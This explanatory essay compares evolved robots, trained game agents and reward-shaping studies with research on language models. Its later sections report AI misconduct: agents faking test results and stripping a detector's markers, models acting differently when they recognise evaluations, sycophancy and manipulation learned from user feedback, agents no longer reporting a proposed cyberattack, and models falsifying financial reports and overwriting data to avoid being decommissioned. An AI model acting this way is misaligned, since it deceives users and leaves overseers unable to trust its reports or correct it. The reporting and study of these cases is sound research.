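The Darwin Gödel Machine, which researchers at Sakana and the University of British Columbia presented in May 2025, evolves programming agents that rewrite their own code. At each step, the system picks an agent from an archive, lets it modify itself, scores the new version on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it still works. After 80 steps, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks in a standard benchmark, compared with 20% for the first. The researchers, including Jeff Clune, who had helped organise the collection of anecdotes, looked for reward hacking from the start.

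Agents sometimes claimed to have run tests when they had not, and then treated the invented results as real. In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded agents for avoiding such false claims, which a detector identified from markers in the agents' logs. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, despite instructions not to change them. As in Krcah's jumping problem, the repaired measure could be gamed in a new way. The archive kept every version and every change, which helped the researchers find the hack but did not prevent it.

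### Models that recognise tests

Ofria's organisms reacted to a few fixed numbers, but a language model can pick up much subtler signs of a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use. The models estimated how likely each one was to be a test. Their score was how often they rated a random test above a random real case, so guessing would score 50%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83%, and a group of people scored 92%. Both were better at spotting tests in which a model acted as an agent.

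That study asked the models directly, but researchers can also measure how often a model raises the subject unprompted. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in about 13% of the transcripts from its automated safety tests. In February 2026 it reported that the outside tester Apollo Research had seen this so often in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that Apollo's usual tests could provide little evidence about the model's alignment without much more work. These rates are lower bounds on how often models recognise tests, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

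In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research tested whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, as part of work on training models not to act covertly against their instructions. The training reduced covert actions by o3 from 13% to 0.4% of test cases, but the model also mentioned more often that it might be in a test. Covert actions became more frequent when the researchers removed such remarks from its reasoning, and rarer when they strengthened them. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from recognising the tests. The effect fell far short of the complete reversal that Ofria saw, and covert actions remained less common than before the training.

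The two behaviours probably also have different origins. In Avida, the screen deleted fast organisms that did not react to the test, so it selected directly for the reaction. Language models can learn what tests look like from ordinary text, which includes many published tests, and may recognise one even if training never rewarded them for doing so.

Making tests more realistic is like Ofria's randomising of the numbers. It removes cues that reveal a test, but a limited number of tests can still miss behaviour that is rare or depends on an unusual situation. His final remedy is like monitoring models in use, which is harder with language models than it was in Avida. Ofria knew exactly what he wanted to prevent, could measure it in every organism and could delete any organism that did it before it reproduced. A monitor for a language model has to judge whether an action is harmful, often from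 incomplete information, and the action may already have had its effect by the time anyone stops the model.

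## Foraging robots that evolved to signal or to hide

Ofria's organisms evolved to get past an experimenter's test. Agents can also evolve to hide things from one another, and researchers in Lausanne found that whether they do depends on how they are bred. In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) put ten simulated robots at a time into an arena three metres square, with food near one corner and poison near the opposite one. Both gave off red light, so a robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the disc of paper underneath, grey for food and black for poison. Each robot gained a point for every 50 milliseconds at the food and lost one for every 50 milliseconds at the poison.

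A robot could also switch on a ring of blue lights that the others could see. There was no direct penalty for using the lights, but only eight of the ten robots could fit around the food, and they sometimes pushed one another away. A robot that drew others to the food therefore risked losing its place.

The controller had ten inputs wired directly to three outputs, two for the tracks and one for the light. The genome set the 30 connection strengths, which stayed fixed during a robot's life. Each population had 100 colonies of ten robots and evolved for 500 generations. The researchers later loaded evolved genomes into real robots, which behaved the same way.

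### Four ways to breed a colony

The researchers varied two things. A colony consisted either of ten clones or of ten unrelated robots. The parents of the next generation were either the 200 robots with the best individual scores or all 200 robots from the 20 best colonies. The researchers ran 20 populations for each combination, and 20 more with the lights disabled for comparison:

| Colony members | Whom selection copied | Effect of having lights on the colony's score | Where robots shone |
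|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | Best colonies | Higher | Near food in 12 populations, near poison in 8 |
| Clones | Best individuals | Higher | Near food or, less reliably, near poison |
| Unrelated | Best colonies | Higher | Near food or, less reliably, near poison |
| Unrelated | Best individuals | Lower | Away from food |

When the ten robots are clones, scoring them individually still favours helpful signals, because their shared genome gets more copies into the top 200 if all ten feed well.

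Signalling at the food worked better than signalling at the poison, scoring about 260 against 197 in the first row of the table. But no population in that row changed strategy in the last 200 generations. If a colony has evolved to flee blue light, a robot that starts shining at the food drives the others away from it, so selection removes the first step towards the better strategy. Four populations in the second and third rows did switch. Robots in those rows shone only about a fifth of the time when they detected poison, compared with 82% in the first row, so they lost less by switching.

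In the last row, robots turned on their lights when they were far from the food, and in 17 of 20 populations other robots were still attracted to blue light. These colonies did worse than colonies with no lights.

### How concealment evolved

Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, traced how robots came to keep approaching a misleading light, using unrelated robots and individual selection. They first made every robot emit blue light at random, half of the time. As robots got better at finding the food and staying there, more of them gathered around it, and their combined light indicated where the food was even though no robot was signalling. Within ten generations, robots had evolved to approach blue light.

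The researchers then let the robots' use of light evolve. They measured how well blue light indicated where the food was on a scale from 0 to 1. A value of 0.12 means, for example, that the food lies in the brightest quarter of a robot's view 52% of the time and in each of the other quarters 16% of the time. The measure reached 0.12 in generation 16 and then fell steeply until generation 46, as robots lit up less and less near the food. From generation 53 on, they were less likely to light up near the food than near the poison.

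In these robots, one connection runs from the sensor that detects the food's paper disc to the output that controls the light. A mutation that makes this connection strongly negative switches the light off at the food. Fewer competitors then arrive, so the robot keeps its place and scores more, and the mutation spreads. Nothing in the robot represents deceiving others. Its controller has no input for what other robots know and can't remember how they reacted. "Deceptive" describes the behavior's effect on the other robots, which is enough for selection to favor it.

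Concealment never became complete, because it weakened the selection that produced it. Once blue light was a poor guide to food, robots were less attracted to it, so a robot that shone at the food lost less. Mutations that switched the light back on could then persist. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never shone at the food, but 11.2% shone there more than half the time. The evidence for this explanation is suggestive but weak, since the correlation between attraction to light and selection against shining averaged only 0.13 and was significant in 11 of the 20 populations.

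In another experiment, Mitri and colleagues cut the mutation rate a hundredfold halfway through. The robots then emitted light near the food 8% of the time instead of 12%, but the light revealed just as much information. With fewer harmful mutations, the robots foraged better, so more of them gathered at the food, which made up for the rarer light.

### Hamilton's rule

The biologist W. D. Hamilton published a rule in 1964 that explains most of the table. Help spreads when

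$rb > c$

where $c$ is what the helper loses, $b$ is what the others gain, and $r$ is their relatedness, roughly how much likelier they are than a random member of the population to carry the same genes. Suppose that sharing some food costs the helper 1 point and gives the recipient 4. Between full siblings, $r$ is 0.5 and $rb$ is 2, so sharing spreads. Between cousins, $r$ is 0.125 and $rb$ is only 0.5, so it dies out. Between clones, any help that benefits the recipient more than it costs the helper will spread. Between unrelated robots none will, unless selection copies whole colonies, in which case a robot that loses its place at the food can still reproduce because its colony did well.

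The signalling experiments couldn't test Hamilton's rule exactly, because the cost of a signal depended on how crowded the food already was. Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, set the costs and benefits themselves. Groups of eight simulated robots pushed food items to a white wall. One output of each robot's controller determined whether the robot kept an item and earned $c$, or shared it, earning nothing and splitting $b$ among the other seven.

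The researchers set relatedness by varying how many robots in a group were clones. For example, in a group of six clones and two robots with unique genomes, 30 of the 56 ordered pairs are clones, so $r$ is about 0.54. They tested five levels of relatedness with each of five cost-to-benefit ratios, running 20 populations of 200 groups for each combination.

Sharing became common whenever $r$ was greater than $c/b$ and rare whenever it was smaller. When the two were equal, robots shared about half the time on average, as they had at the start, but populations drifted to very different levels of sharing. The rule held even though mutations often had large effects, and the effects of about 59% of those tested depended on another gene. The test was favourable to the rule in one respect, because a shared item was always worth the same however many other robots shared. Waibel and colleagues point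 out that real costs and benefits often depend on what others do.

Experiments with less artificial choices gave similar results. Floreano and Keller describe robots that could push small tokens alone or large tokens together. A large token earned one point for each of the ten robots in the group, while a small one earned one point only for the robot that pushed it. Unrelated robots always specialised in small tokens, since a large one was worth no more to a robot pushing it and was harder to move. Related robots pushed the large ones to their own disadvantage, according to *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*. In the simulations of *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, unrelated robots helped their partners less often than they would have by chance.

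### A reward evolved for the group

These robots inherited fixed behaviour. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, asked whether agents that learn could inherit a reward that makes them cooperate. They used two games for five players, each lasting 1,000 steps:

- **Cleanup.** Agents earn 1 for each apple they collect. Waste builds up in a river, and apples grow more slowly as it does, eventually not at all. Cleaning earns nothing and takes an agent away from the apples.
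- **Harvest.** Apples grow back faster when there are other apples nearby, and never grow back in a patch that agents have stripped bare. Each agent gains by picking quickly, but the group then runs out.

Each agent learned from its own apples plus an extra reward. A tiny neural network computed the extra reward from how much all five players had recently earned, and evolution set the network's weights. In the main method, the five players in a game shared one reward network, but each had its own policy, the network that chose its actions. Evolution scored each policy by what its own agent earned and each reward network by what the whole group earned.

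Suppose one agent cleans while the other four collect 100 apples. If evolution scores each agent's reward network individually, the cleaner's network scores 0 and disappears. If all five agents share a network and evolution scores the group, a network that leads an agent to clean scores 100, while one that leads no agent to clean scores 0.

The results fit this reasoning. With no extra reward, groups scored about 0 in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest, which is what agents get by picking as fast as they can. Giving each agent its own evolved reward network didn't help in Cleanup and helped only moderately in Harvest. Shared networks performed about as well as a hand-designed reward for fairness. Individual networks did equally well if the program matched cooperative agents with one another, but that requires a reliable measure of who is cooperative.

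The evolved rewards also differed between the games. In Cleanup, agents apparently only needed to find other agents' earnings rewarding. Harvest required a more complex reward, perhaps because an agent that simply enjoys others' earnings has no reason to mind when they pick too much. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their agents knew exactly what the others earned, which real agents rarely do.

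Compared with the Lausanne robots, the five players were like clones in sharing rewards but like unrelated robots in having different policies. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of sharing a network from the effect of scoring the group, because the two always occurred together. But it shows that a designer can get cooperative drives without specifying them, by choosing the unit that selection copies. In the Lausanne experiments too, robots with the same bodies and task evolved helpful or misleading signals depending on that choice.

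### Whose reward trains whom

When developers train a team of language models, they also decide whether the models share weights, as clones share genes, and whose reward each model is trained on. Sharing weights is not enough to make them cooperate. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) had copies of one model divide ten coins. In each round, a coin is worth 10 to one player and 1 to the other, and the players exchange messages before saying how many coins they want. If the player who values the coins more always gets all ten, each player averages 50 per round. If both always ask for all ten, they split the coins equally and average 27.5.

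Models that learned from their own rewards ended up at 27.5, while those that learned from the sum of both players' rewards reached 49.9. The first result differs from the Lausanne experiments, where clones evolved helpful signals even under individual selection. This is probably because evolution copies a genome according to how well its robots do when they all behave alike. In this training, the update credits each move only with what it earned the player who made it, even though the other player is a copy. The rule that assigns credit is therefore the closest counterpart to the level of selection.

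The cooperative models were easy to exploit, averaging 17.5 against greedy models, which averaged 50.6. Another model, trained against a fixed opponent, sometimes told it that scissors beat rock to claim more coins, and the opponent accepted this. Piche and colleagues had more success with a method that takes the other player's gains into account and trains models to reciprocate both cooperation and greed. These models averaged 41.6 with one another and lost only slightly to greedy ones, although two of eight training runs still produced greedy models.

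A shared reward can also hide a lack of cooperation. In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, Mao and Perrault (2026) found that a team's reward in a cooking game rose because one agent had learned to do all the work while its partner idled. The agents did cooperate in a version that required them to hand things over. Colony selection can have a similar fault because it copies a good colony's poor foragers along with its good ones. This may be why unrelated robots under colony selection scored lowest in Lausanne when the lights were off.

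Designers can instead reward the helpful act directly. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) rewards copies of a model for the useful statements in their messages to teammates, even if the team fails.

The nearest equivalent to clones under colony selection is Avalon-M1-Mini, a model trained to work as a small company (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026, *Avalon-M1*). One copy acts as chief executive and hires up to eight others, and training applies a single collective reward to everything they all write. The researchers compare the shared weights to a gene pool. Across 200 training steps, the share of team runs in which a hired agent planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10% to nearly 60%.

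This helpfulness did not carry over reliably to games outside the training. In one game, eight agents each chose between a small certain payoff and a larger one that required six of them to cooperate. The share cooperating fell from 98% to 56%, and agents increasingly cited the safety of the certain payoff in their reasoning. Agents also spent much less on harming a rival team, but gave almost nothing to a pool that benefited both teams.

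The researchers also tested whether agents would report problems to people outside the team. Agents almost always refused to take part in harmful acts. But when other agents proposed a cyberattack, the share of runs in which an agent told the human evaluators fell from 77% at step 50 to zero by the end. Reporting also nearly stopped in a scenario about taking control from humans. In a scenario about a falsified safety report, it fell and then largely recovered.

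This probably has a different cause from the robots' concealment, though the two look alike. A robot that shone at the food lost points, so selection acted against shining. Training never rewarded reports to outsiders, but apparently never penalised them either. Zarov and colleagues suggest that the lack of reward biased agents towards their own team. They didn't train an agent on its own on the same tasks for comparison, so the collective reward may not be responsible. They plan to try rewarding reports to outsiders in future training.

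## Agents trained by people: AutonoMouse, Norns and NERO

Most of the experimenters discussed so far fixed their rules before a run and then waited for the results. A trainer who watches an agent can correct it during the run. This should give people more control, but only if the agent learns what the trainer meant to teach.

### A robot mouse and its reinforcement program

In the early 1990s Marco Dorigo and Marco Colombetti in Milan taught small robots by *shaping*, the psychologist B. F. Skinner's word for rewarding successive steps towards a behaviour. One of their robots, the AutonoMouse, learned to approach a light. Dorigo (1995) reports in *Alecsys and the AutonoMouse* that it could still learn this with noisy signals or damaged parts.

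The AutonoMouse's controller was a set of if-then rules, each with a strength. *Crawling Towards the Light*, Shalizi's 1999 review of the pair's book, explains how it learned. When several rules applied but proposed different actions, the stronger rule usually won. A reward then strengthened the rules behind the action, a punishment weakened them, and part of the change passed back to the rules that had triggered them. A genetic algorithm bred new rules from strong ones.

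People shaped the robot by writing a second program, the reinforcement program, which set the robot's rewards by evaluating its behaviour step by step. This program had to produce only a single number, which *Incremental Robot Shaping* (1998) describes as much easier than working out how wrong each action was.

Suppose the robot should chase lights but run for shelter when it hears a loud noise. The recommended schedule is:

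1. Train one module to follow lights, with no input about noise or shelter.
2. Train another to reach shelter, with no input about lights.
3. Freeze both, so that they stop learning.
4. Train a coordinator to choose between them.

The division makes the search much smaller. A rule can require an input to be on, require it to be off, or ignore it, so ten on-off inputs allow $3^{10}$, or 59,049, different conditions. Two modules with five inputs each have only $3^5$, or 243, conditions per module. The coordinator mainly has to learn that hiding takes priority.

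In *Robot shaping*, Dorigo and Colombetti (1994) got the best results when both the controller and the training strategy matched the structure of the behaviour. A controller with no modules did better when they trained the whole behaviour at once. The modular method therefore requires a trainer who knows something about how the robot works inside.

### What a poor training policy teaches

Rewards for a single module are often easy to choose. Shalizi points out that choosing them for the coordinator is harder, because rewards that look right at each step must also produce the right behaviour overall. He adds, with regret, that rewards and punishments together worked better than rewards alone.

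The trainer also has to decide whether to reward the move the robot attempted or the result it achieved. If the motors are wired backwards, a trainer who rewards every attempted turn towards the light will teach the robot to turn away from it. A trainer who rewards getting closer avoids this mistake, but will punish a correct turn if the light moves away at that moment.

Training a robot to perform a sequence causes another problem. If a robot must visit a red lamp and a blue lamp alternately, its sensors give the same readings halfway between them on every trip, so it needs an internal record of which lamp comes next. The trainer can't see that record and may punish a sensible move. Colombetti and Dorigo (1994), who used a program as the trainer, got better results by adding communication in both directions. An extra sensor registered whether the last signal was a reward or a punishment,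 so the robot could use the signal as information as well as reinforcement, and rules for recovering from errors then emerged. The robot could also signal its internal state to the trainer.

### A Norn's hunger

Norns are the small furry animals in the computer game *Creatures*, which had sold 600,000 copies by 1998, according to Times Higher Education. Grand, Cliff and Malhotra (1996), in *Creatures*, describe their design. Each Norn has a simulated body chemistry and a brain of about 1,000 neurons, and its genes specify both. Hunger works roughly like this:

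1. **Chemical.** A hunger chemical builds up while the Norn goes without food, and its level sets the activity of a hunger neuron.
2. **Action.** That neuron and the ones for objects in view activate neurons for possible actions. The most active action wins, say eating.
3. **Reward.** Food releases another chemical, which reacts with the hunger chemical and turns it into a reward chemical.
4. **Learning.** The reward chemical strengthens connections that were active shortly before, so the Norn is more likely to eat the next time it is hungry and near food.

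This is Hull's drive reduction as a chemical reaction. If there is no hunger chemical left to react, eating brings no reward.

The user can't control any of this directly. Tickling a Norn with the mouse pointer adds reward and slapping it adds punishment, but both act on whichever connections were recently active. If a Norn eats a carrot and then picks up a ball, a late tickle for the carrot may teach it to pick up balls. The user can also type simple commands, but these only add some activity to a brain already driven by hunger, boredom and fear, so a very hungry Norn may well ignore them.

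Breeding makes Norns even harder to control, because the young inherit a mixture of their parents' genes, with mutations, and none of the training. Toby Simpson, the chief technology officer of the company behind the game, told Tes in *Gene genies*, "We have always been surprised by this software". Players of the 1998 sequel complained that many Norns stopped looking after themselves after about an hour of life, and called this "one hour stupidity syndrome". Hobbyists responded by editing the genome. These accounts are anecdotal, and nobody seems to have measured how reliably users could train a Norn.

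### Sliders for a fitness function

*Real-Time Neuroevolution in the NERO Video Game* (Stanley, Bryant and Miikkulainen, 2005) presents a game in which the player trains a team of simulated soldiers and then sends it to fight another player's team. The soldiers' neural networks do not learn during their lives. The player instead controls their training by changing the fitness function while the population evolves.

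NERO replaces its robots one at a time. An ordinary genetic algorithm tests a whole generation and then replaces it, so a player would see no change for a while and then a sudden one. With 50 robots on the field, NERO removes a poor performer every 20 ticks of the game clock and adds a child of two good ones. It protects any robot younger than 500 ticks, because its score is not yet reliable. About 25 of the 50 are protected at any moment.

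In NERO, the player moves sliders for behaviors such as approaching the enemy, hitting a target, avoiding fire and staying together. Each slider sets a weight, which can be negative, and a robot's fitness is the weighted sum of its scores. For example, suppose robot A scores 0.9 for approaching and 0.1 for hitting, while robot B scores 0.3 and 0.6. With weights of 1 for approaching and 0.5 for hitting, A is fitter, at 0.95 to B's 0.6. If the player swaps the weights, B is fitter, at 0.75 to A's 0.55, and its descendants start to become more common. Recent performance counts for more than older performance, so a new setting takes effect quickly.

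Stanley and colleagues used the sliders to turn a population that had evolved to seek the enemy into one that avoided it. The robots backed away, which kept the enemy in view and in their line of fire, although there was no slider for this. Players could also train a skill in stages, starting with an open field and then adding a gun turret or walls. Players needed no knowledge of machine learning, which Stanley, Bryant and colleagues (2006) regard as one of the main attractions.

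But players can only use the sliders to reward what the game measures. If a wall separates the robots from the enemy, a robot that presses against the wall may score better for closeness than one that has started to walk round it. Players therefore had to introduce mazes gradually. Some robots found a way to wriggle up and over the walls, which Lehman and colleagues include in their collection of simulator exploits.

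Populations also lost old skills once the player moved on to a new exercise, because nothing in the score protected those skills. In 2005 Thomas D'Silva and colleagues reduced this forgetting by storing genomes from earlier exercises and breeding them back into the population. Miikkulainen, Bryant and colleagues write in *Computational Intelligence in Games* that human knowledge can control the kinds of solutions that evolve. That seems right for broad tendencies such as attack or retreat, but evolution determined details such as running backwards.

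### Praise that a learner can collect for ever

Animal trainers often reward each step in the right direction, but doing this with a learner that simply maximises reward can keep it from ever finishing the task.

In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues asked people to train virtual dogs in a yard of nine tiles. A path ran up the left side and along the top to a house in the corner, and the other four tiles were garden. The dog had to reach the house, four steps away, without entering the garden. After each step, the participant could choose a response on a scale from a shock (−1) to a treat (+1), with scolding, doing nothing and praise (+0.5) in between.

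Suppose a participant praises every step onto the path and gives a treat for entering the house. A dog next to the house can go in, earn 1 and end the day. If it walks up and down the path instead, it earns 0.5 per step, which is worth $0.5/(1-0.9) = 5$ with a discount of $\gamma = 0.9$, so a dog that maximizes discounted reward never goes home.

In the first experiment, 36 of 39 participants created such loops, giving feedback that would have rewarded a dog for going round in circles, even by their own judgement of what dogs like. The result was similar when the scale offered only physical rewards and punishments, or only words.

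Ho and colleagues compared the literal learner with one that treats feedback as evidence about what the teacher wants. It considers every possible target behaviour $\pi^*$ and updates its belief in each one:

$P(\pi^* \mid \text{history}) \propto P(\pi^*)\,\prod_i P(f_i \mid s_i, a_i, \pi^*)$

Here $f_i$ is the feedback for action $a_i$ in situation $s_i$. Praise for a step makes every behaviour that includes that step more probable. More praise for the same step confirms the belief but gives this learner no reason to repeat the step for further praise.

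In a later experiment, 180 people each trained one dog that actually learned from them. By the end, dogs of both kinds mostly stayed on the path, but only those that interpreted the feedback went into the house consistently. People whose dogs were looping did not reduce their praise for the steps along the way. A simulated trainer that rewarded only entering the house and punished mistakes succeeded with every type of learner, so the task was teachable.

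This is good evidence that people do not naturally design rewards for a literal maximiser, but weaker evidence of what they intend. In the first experiment, 16 of the 39 participants rewarded almost any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction, which fits neither theory well. People also praised a dog less as it improved, and after seven perfect days the longest loop no longer earned a reward distinguishable from zero. Another study, *Punishment*, also supports the idea of communication, because people expected a punishment that cost the offender nothing to work as well as a costly one, provided that it carried a message.

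### Changing the learner instead of the trainer

If people keep praising in this way, a designer can change how the learner uses the praise. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, tried this with a simulated robot that started 19 steps from its goal in a 30-cell maze. Trainers pressed one key for reward and another for punishment. Knox and Stone varied the discount factor $\gamma$ from 0, where only the next reward counts, to 1, where distant rewards count in full.

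Robots that looked further ahead did worse. Of the 42 trainers, 35 gave rewards that would lead a robot with $\gamma = 1$ to prefer at least one loop to the goal. Knox and Stone also used records of 19 people training a simulated car to climb a hill to train new agents on the rewards those people would have given. With $\gamma = 1$, all 19 agents failed completely. In the maze, trainers adapted a little, and most of those with far-sighted robots gave more punishment than reward, but this was often not enough.

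A short-sighted robot avoids the loops because it does whatever earned the most praise in each cell, but the trainer has to teach it every step. Knox and Stone found a better remedy. They sent the robot back to the start when it reached the goal and let it go on collecting reward, so reaching the goal no longer ended its reward. Robots with $\gamma = 0.99$ then did about as well as short-sighted ones, and they seemed to learn where the goal was as well as how to get there. When the researchers blocked the usual route, 9 of the 19 successfully trained robots with $\gamma = 0.99$ found another way, while no robot with $\gamma$ below 0.9 did.

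The remedy may not work in larger worlds. This robot could recalculate the value of all 30 cells many times per step. When Knox and Stone concentrated the calculation on cells near the robot, as larger problems usually require, the robot tended to return to places where it had already been praised. The median time it took to first reach the goal rose from 70 steps to 250.

### Ratings and flattery

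Developers of language models also train on people's approval, usually by having raters compare answers. These raters, and users who click a thumbs-up, may approve of an answer because they think it is correct, because they are grateful, or because it agrees with them. Training rewards the model in the same way in each case.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

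OpenAI's checks before release did not catch the problem. Automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and went ahead. It finished the release on 25 April, began withdrawing the update on 28 April, and needed about a day to restore the previous version. It later promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when test results are good.

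Knox and Stone's short-sighted learner would not have prevented GPT-4o's flattery. The robots looped because they gave weight to rewards far in the future, whereas the flattery was rewarded at once. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes OpenAI's own explanation that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Treating a click as evidence could help, but only if the learner allows for people's liking for agreement. Suppose users approve of these shares of answers:

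| | Good answer | Bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the user | 80% | 60% |
| Disagrees with the user | 50% | 20% |

A learner that takes thumbs-up clicks at face value ranks a bad answer that agrees with the user above a good one that disagrees. A learner that accounts for how often users click on each kind of answer would treat a thumbs-up as stronger evidence of quality when the answer disagrees. A good answer that disagrees is 2.5 times as likely to get a thumbs-up as a bad one that disagrees, while the ratio for answers that agree is only 1.3.

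These numbers are invented, but people do prefer agreement. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2023 that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. In 2025 Myra Cheng and colleagues reported that 11 language models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. Participants who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends, yet they rated its answers more highly and trusted it more. Collecting more ratings of the same kind would therefore not correct the flattery.

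Training on approval can also produce behaviour that most users never see. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users, only some of whom rewarded manipulation. Even when only 2% of users did so, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving normally with almost everyone else. At that rate, a trainer who checked 20 random conversations would have a two-in-three chance of seeing none with these users.

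## Language models placed in survival worlds

Since 2025, researchers have put language models into worlds much like those of the simulated foragers, where agents gather energy, meet rivals and die when their energy runs out. The Khepera evolved its recharging habit because robots whose batteries ran out scored lower. In the language-model versions, by contrast, the weights stay fixed, so these worlds don't select for survival. A model's energy level is just a number in its prompt, and its response to that number must come from its earlier training and the prompt's wording.

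### Attack, sharing and poison

In Sugarscape, a well-known simulation from 1996, agents follow simple fixed rules to gather sugar on a grid. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) replaces those rules with language models. On a 30-by-30 grid, an agent uses 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay put, and a food source supplies 50. Agents can also share energy, send messages, use 150 units to reproduce, or attack a neighbour and take its energy.

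The prompt sets no goal, but it isn't neutral. It tells the agent that it will die if its energy drops below zero and that it can "attack and kill other agents". It also asks for the agent's thoughts and feelings every turn.

Agents running on GPT-4o mini multiplied exponentially over 200 steps when food was plentiful. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that this reflects an intrinsic drive to reproduce. However, agents had only six options, and reproduction was one of them, so an agent that occasionally picked it for no reason would also have left descendants.

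Two harsher tests covered eight models. In one, two agents stood side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. The researchers repeated it after adding a single sentence to the prompt, "You are a player in a simulation game." In the other test, the agent had to fetch treasure from the north within 20 steps, either by a safe path or across poison that the prompt described as deadly. These are the shares of trials in which agents attacked or carried out the task:

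| Model | Attacked | Attacked, "game" prompt | Did the task, safe path | Did the task, poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 50% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
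| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 100% | 83% |

(For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the text of the study describes the effect of the "game" prompt the other way round.)

Masumori and Ikegami conclude that some models learned genuine survival instincts from human writing, but the evidence is thin. Masumori and Ikegami don't state the number of trials, but every percentage is a multiple of a sixth, and the reported spreads also fit six trials per condition. If there were six, GPT-4o attacked in five trials with one prompt and one with the other. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 8% of the time.

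Some models also acted to survive in one test but not in the other. Gemini 2.5 Pro killed its neighbour for energy in half the trials but always walked into the poison. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually avoided the poison, but in 83% of the two-agent trials it gave away some of the little energy it had. A general drive to survive should have affected behaviour in both tests.

Avoiding the poison is also ambiguous, because an agent that cared only about the treasure might reasonably have stayed out to survive long enough to collect it. The models that always complied got only about 7 cells north through the poison, compared with 13 or 14 on the safe path, so they probably died on the way.

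### One line of instructions

Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli (2026), in *The Energy Society*, charged five small models for thinking. Each response costs

$C = 0.015 \times T \times \sqrt{S}$

where $T$ is the number of tokens (pieces of words) the model generates and $S$ is its size in billions of parameters. A response of 1,000 tokens therefore costs a model of size 4 30 units of energy and one of size 9 45 units. Models earn between 200 and 800 units by answering exam questions correctly. A model that runs out is inactive until another donates energy to it.

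Every prompt gave survival as the main motivation. The researchers varied one line, telling the models to maximise either their own energy or the group's total energy. They ran each version five times, for 30 rounds each.

With the selfish goal, no model ever donated. With the group goal, 29% of the actions taken by Google's Gemma4-E4B were donations, and three other models donated too. Nearly all the donated energy went to the two largest models, which kept running out. Gemma also ran out of energy in two of the five runs, which never happened with the selfish goal. One line about the group was evidently enough to make Gemma risk its survival, even though survival was stated in the same prompt as its main motivation.

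Hansen and colleagues also gave the models a cheap way to sabotage jobs so that nobody could earn from them. Only one model used it, a total of four times, and only when it had the selfish goal.

### Threats of dismissal

Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Survive at All Costs*, made survival depend on keeping a job instead of on energy. They made a model the financial manager of an invented company and asked it for five annual reports. In the prompt, they warned that the board would decommission and replace the model after consecutive losses. In a note marked as secret, they added that nobody monitored what the model did to the raw data.

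The company made a profit in the first two years and a loss in the next three. The researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.1, GLM-4.5 and a large Qwen3 model, with five runs each. The models reported accurately in all 20 runs during the profitable years. They reported false profits in 7 runs in the first year of losses, 10 in the second and 14 in the third. In the last year they also overwrote the raw data in 9 runs. In some of their written reasoning, the models said they did this to keep the job. When the researchers later asked about the changes, only GLM-4.5 confessed.

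This is more worrying than an attack on a grid because the models had a clear, ordinary task and falsified the result. But the experiment has no condition in which the company loses money and the model's job is safe. The profitable years can't serve as that control because there was no loss to hide. A model might also fake a profit to please the board, or because a secret note about unmonitored data reads like a hint to tamper with it.

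Lu and colleagues then built SurvivalBench, a set of 1,000 dilemmas in which an AI system can either behave ethically and risk being shut down or save itself by harming society. They asked 20 models for two answers to each dilemma, one to show to users and one reflecting "true inner thoughts" that nobody would see. GPT-5-Chat chose the harmful option in 0.9% of its public answers and 92.7% of its private ones. For Grok 4, the figures were 2.7% and 68.2%. Claude Opus 4.1 chose the harmful option in under 3% of cases in both public and private, but refused to answer about a third of the time.

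The researchers interpret the gap as concealment. I am more cautious because the prompt requires both a public answer and a secret one, which suggests that the two should differ.

One Qwen3 model reversed the pattern, making harmful choices 25.3% of the time in public and 1.3% in private. When the researchers asked three small models for a single answer instead, only 4–8% of the answers were harmful, compared with 14–46% of the same models' private answers, so much of the effect seems to come from the format. Five models that had to propose their own actions rather than choose from a list still proposed harmful ones in 70–94% of a sample of 50 cases, but they too had to supply secret thoughts.

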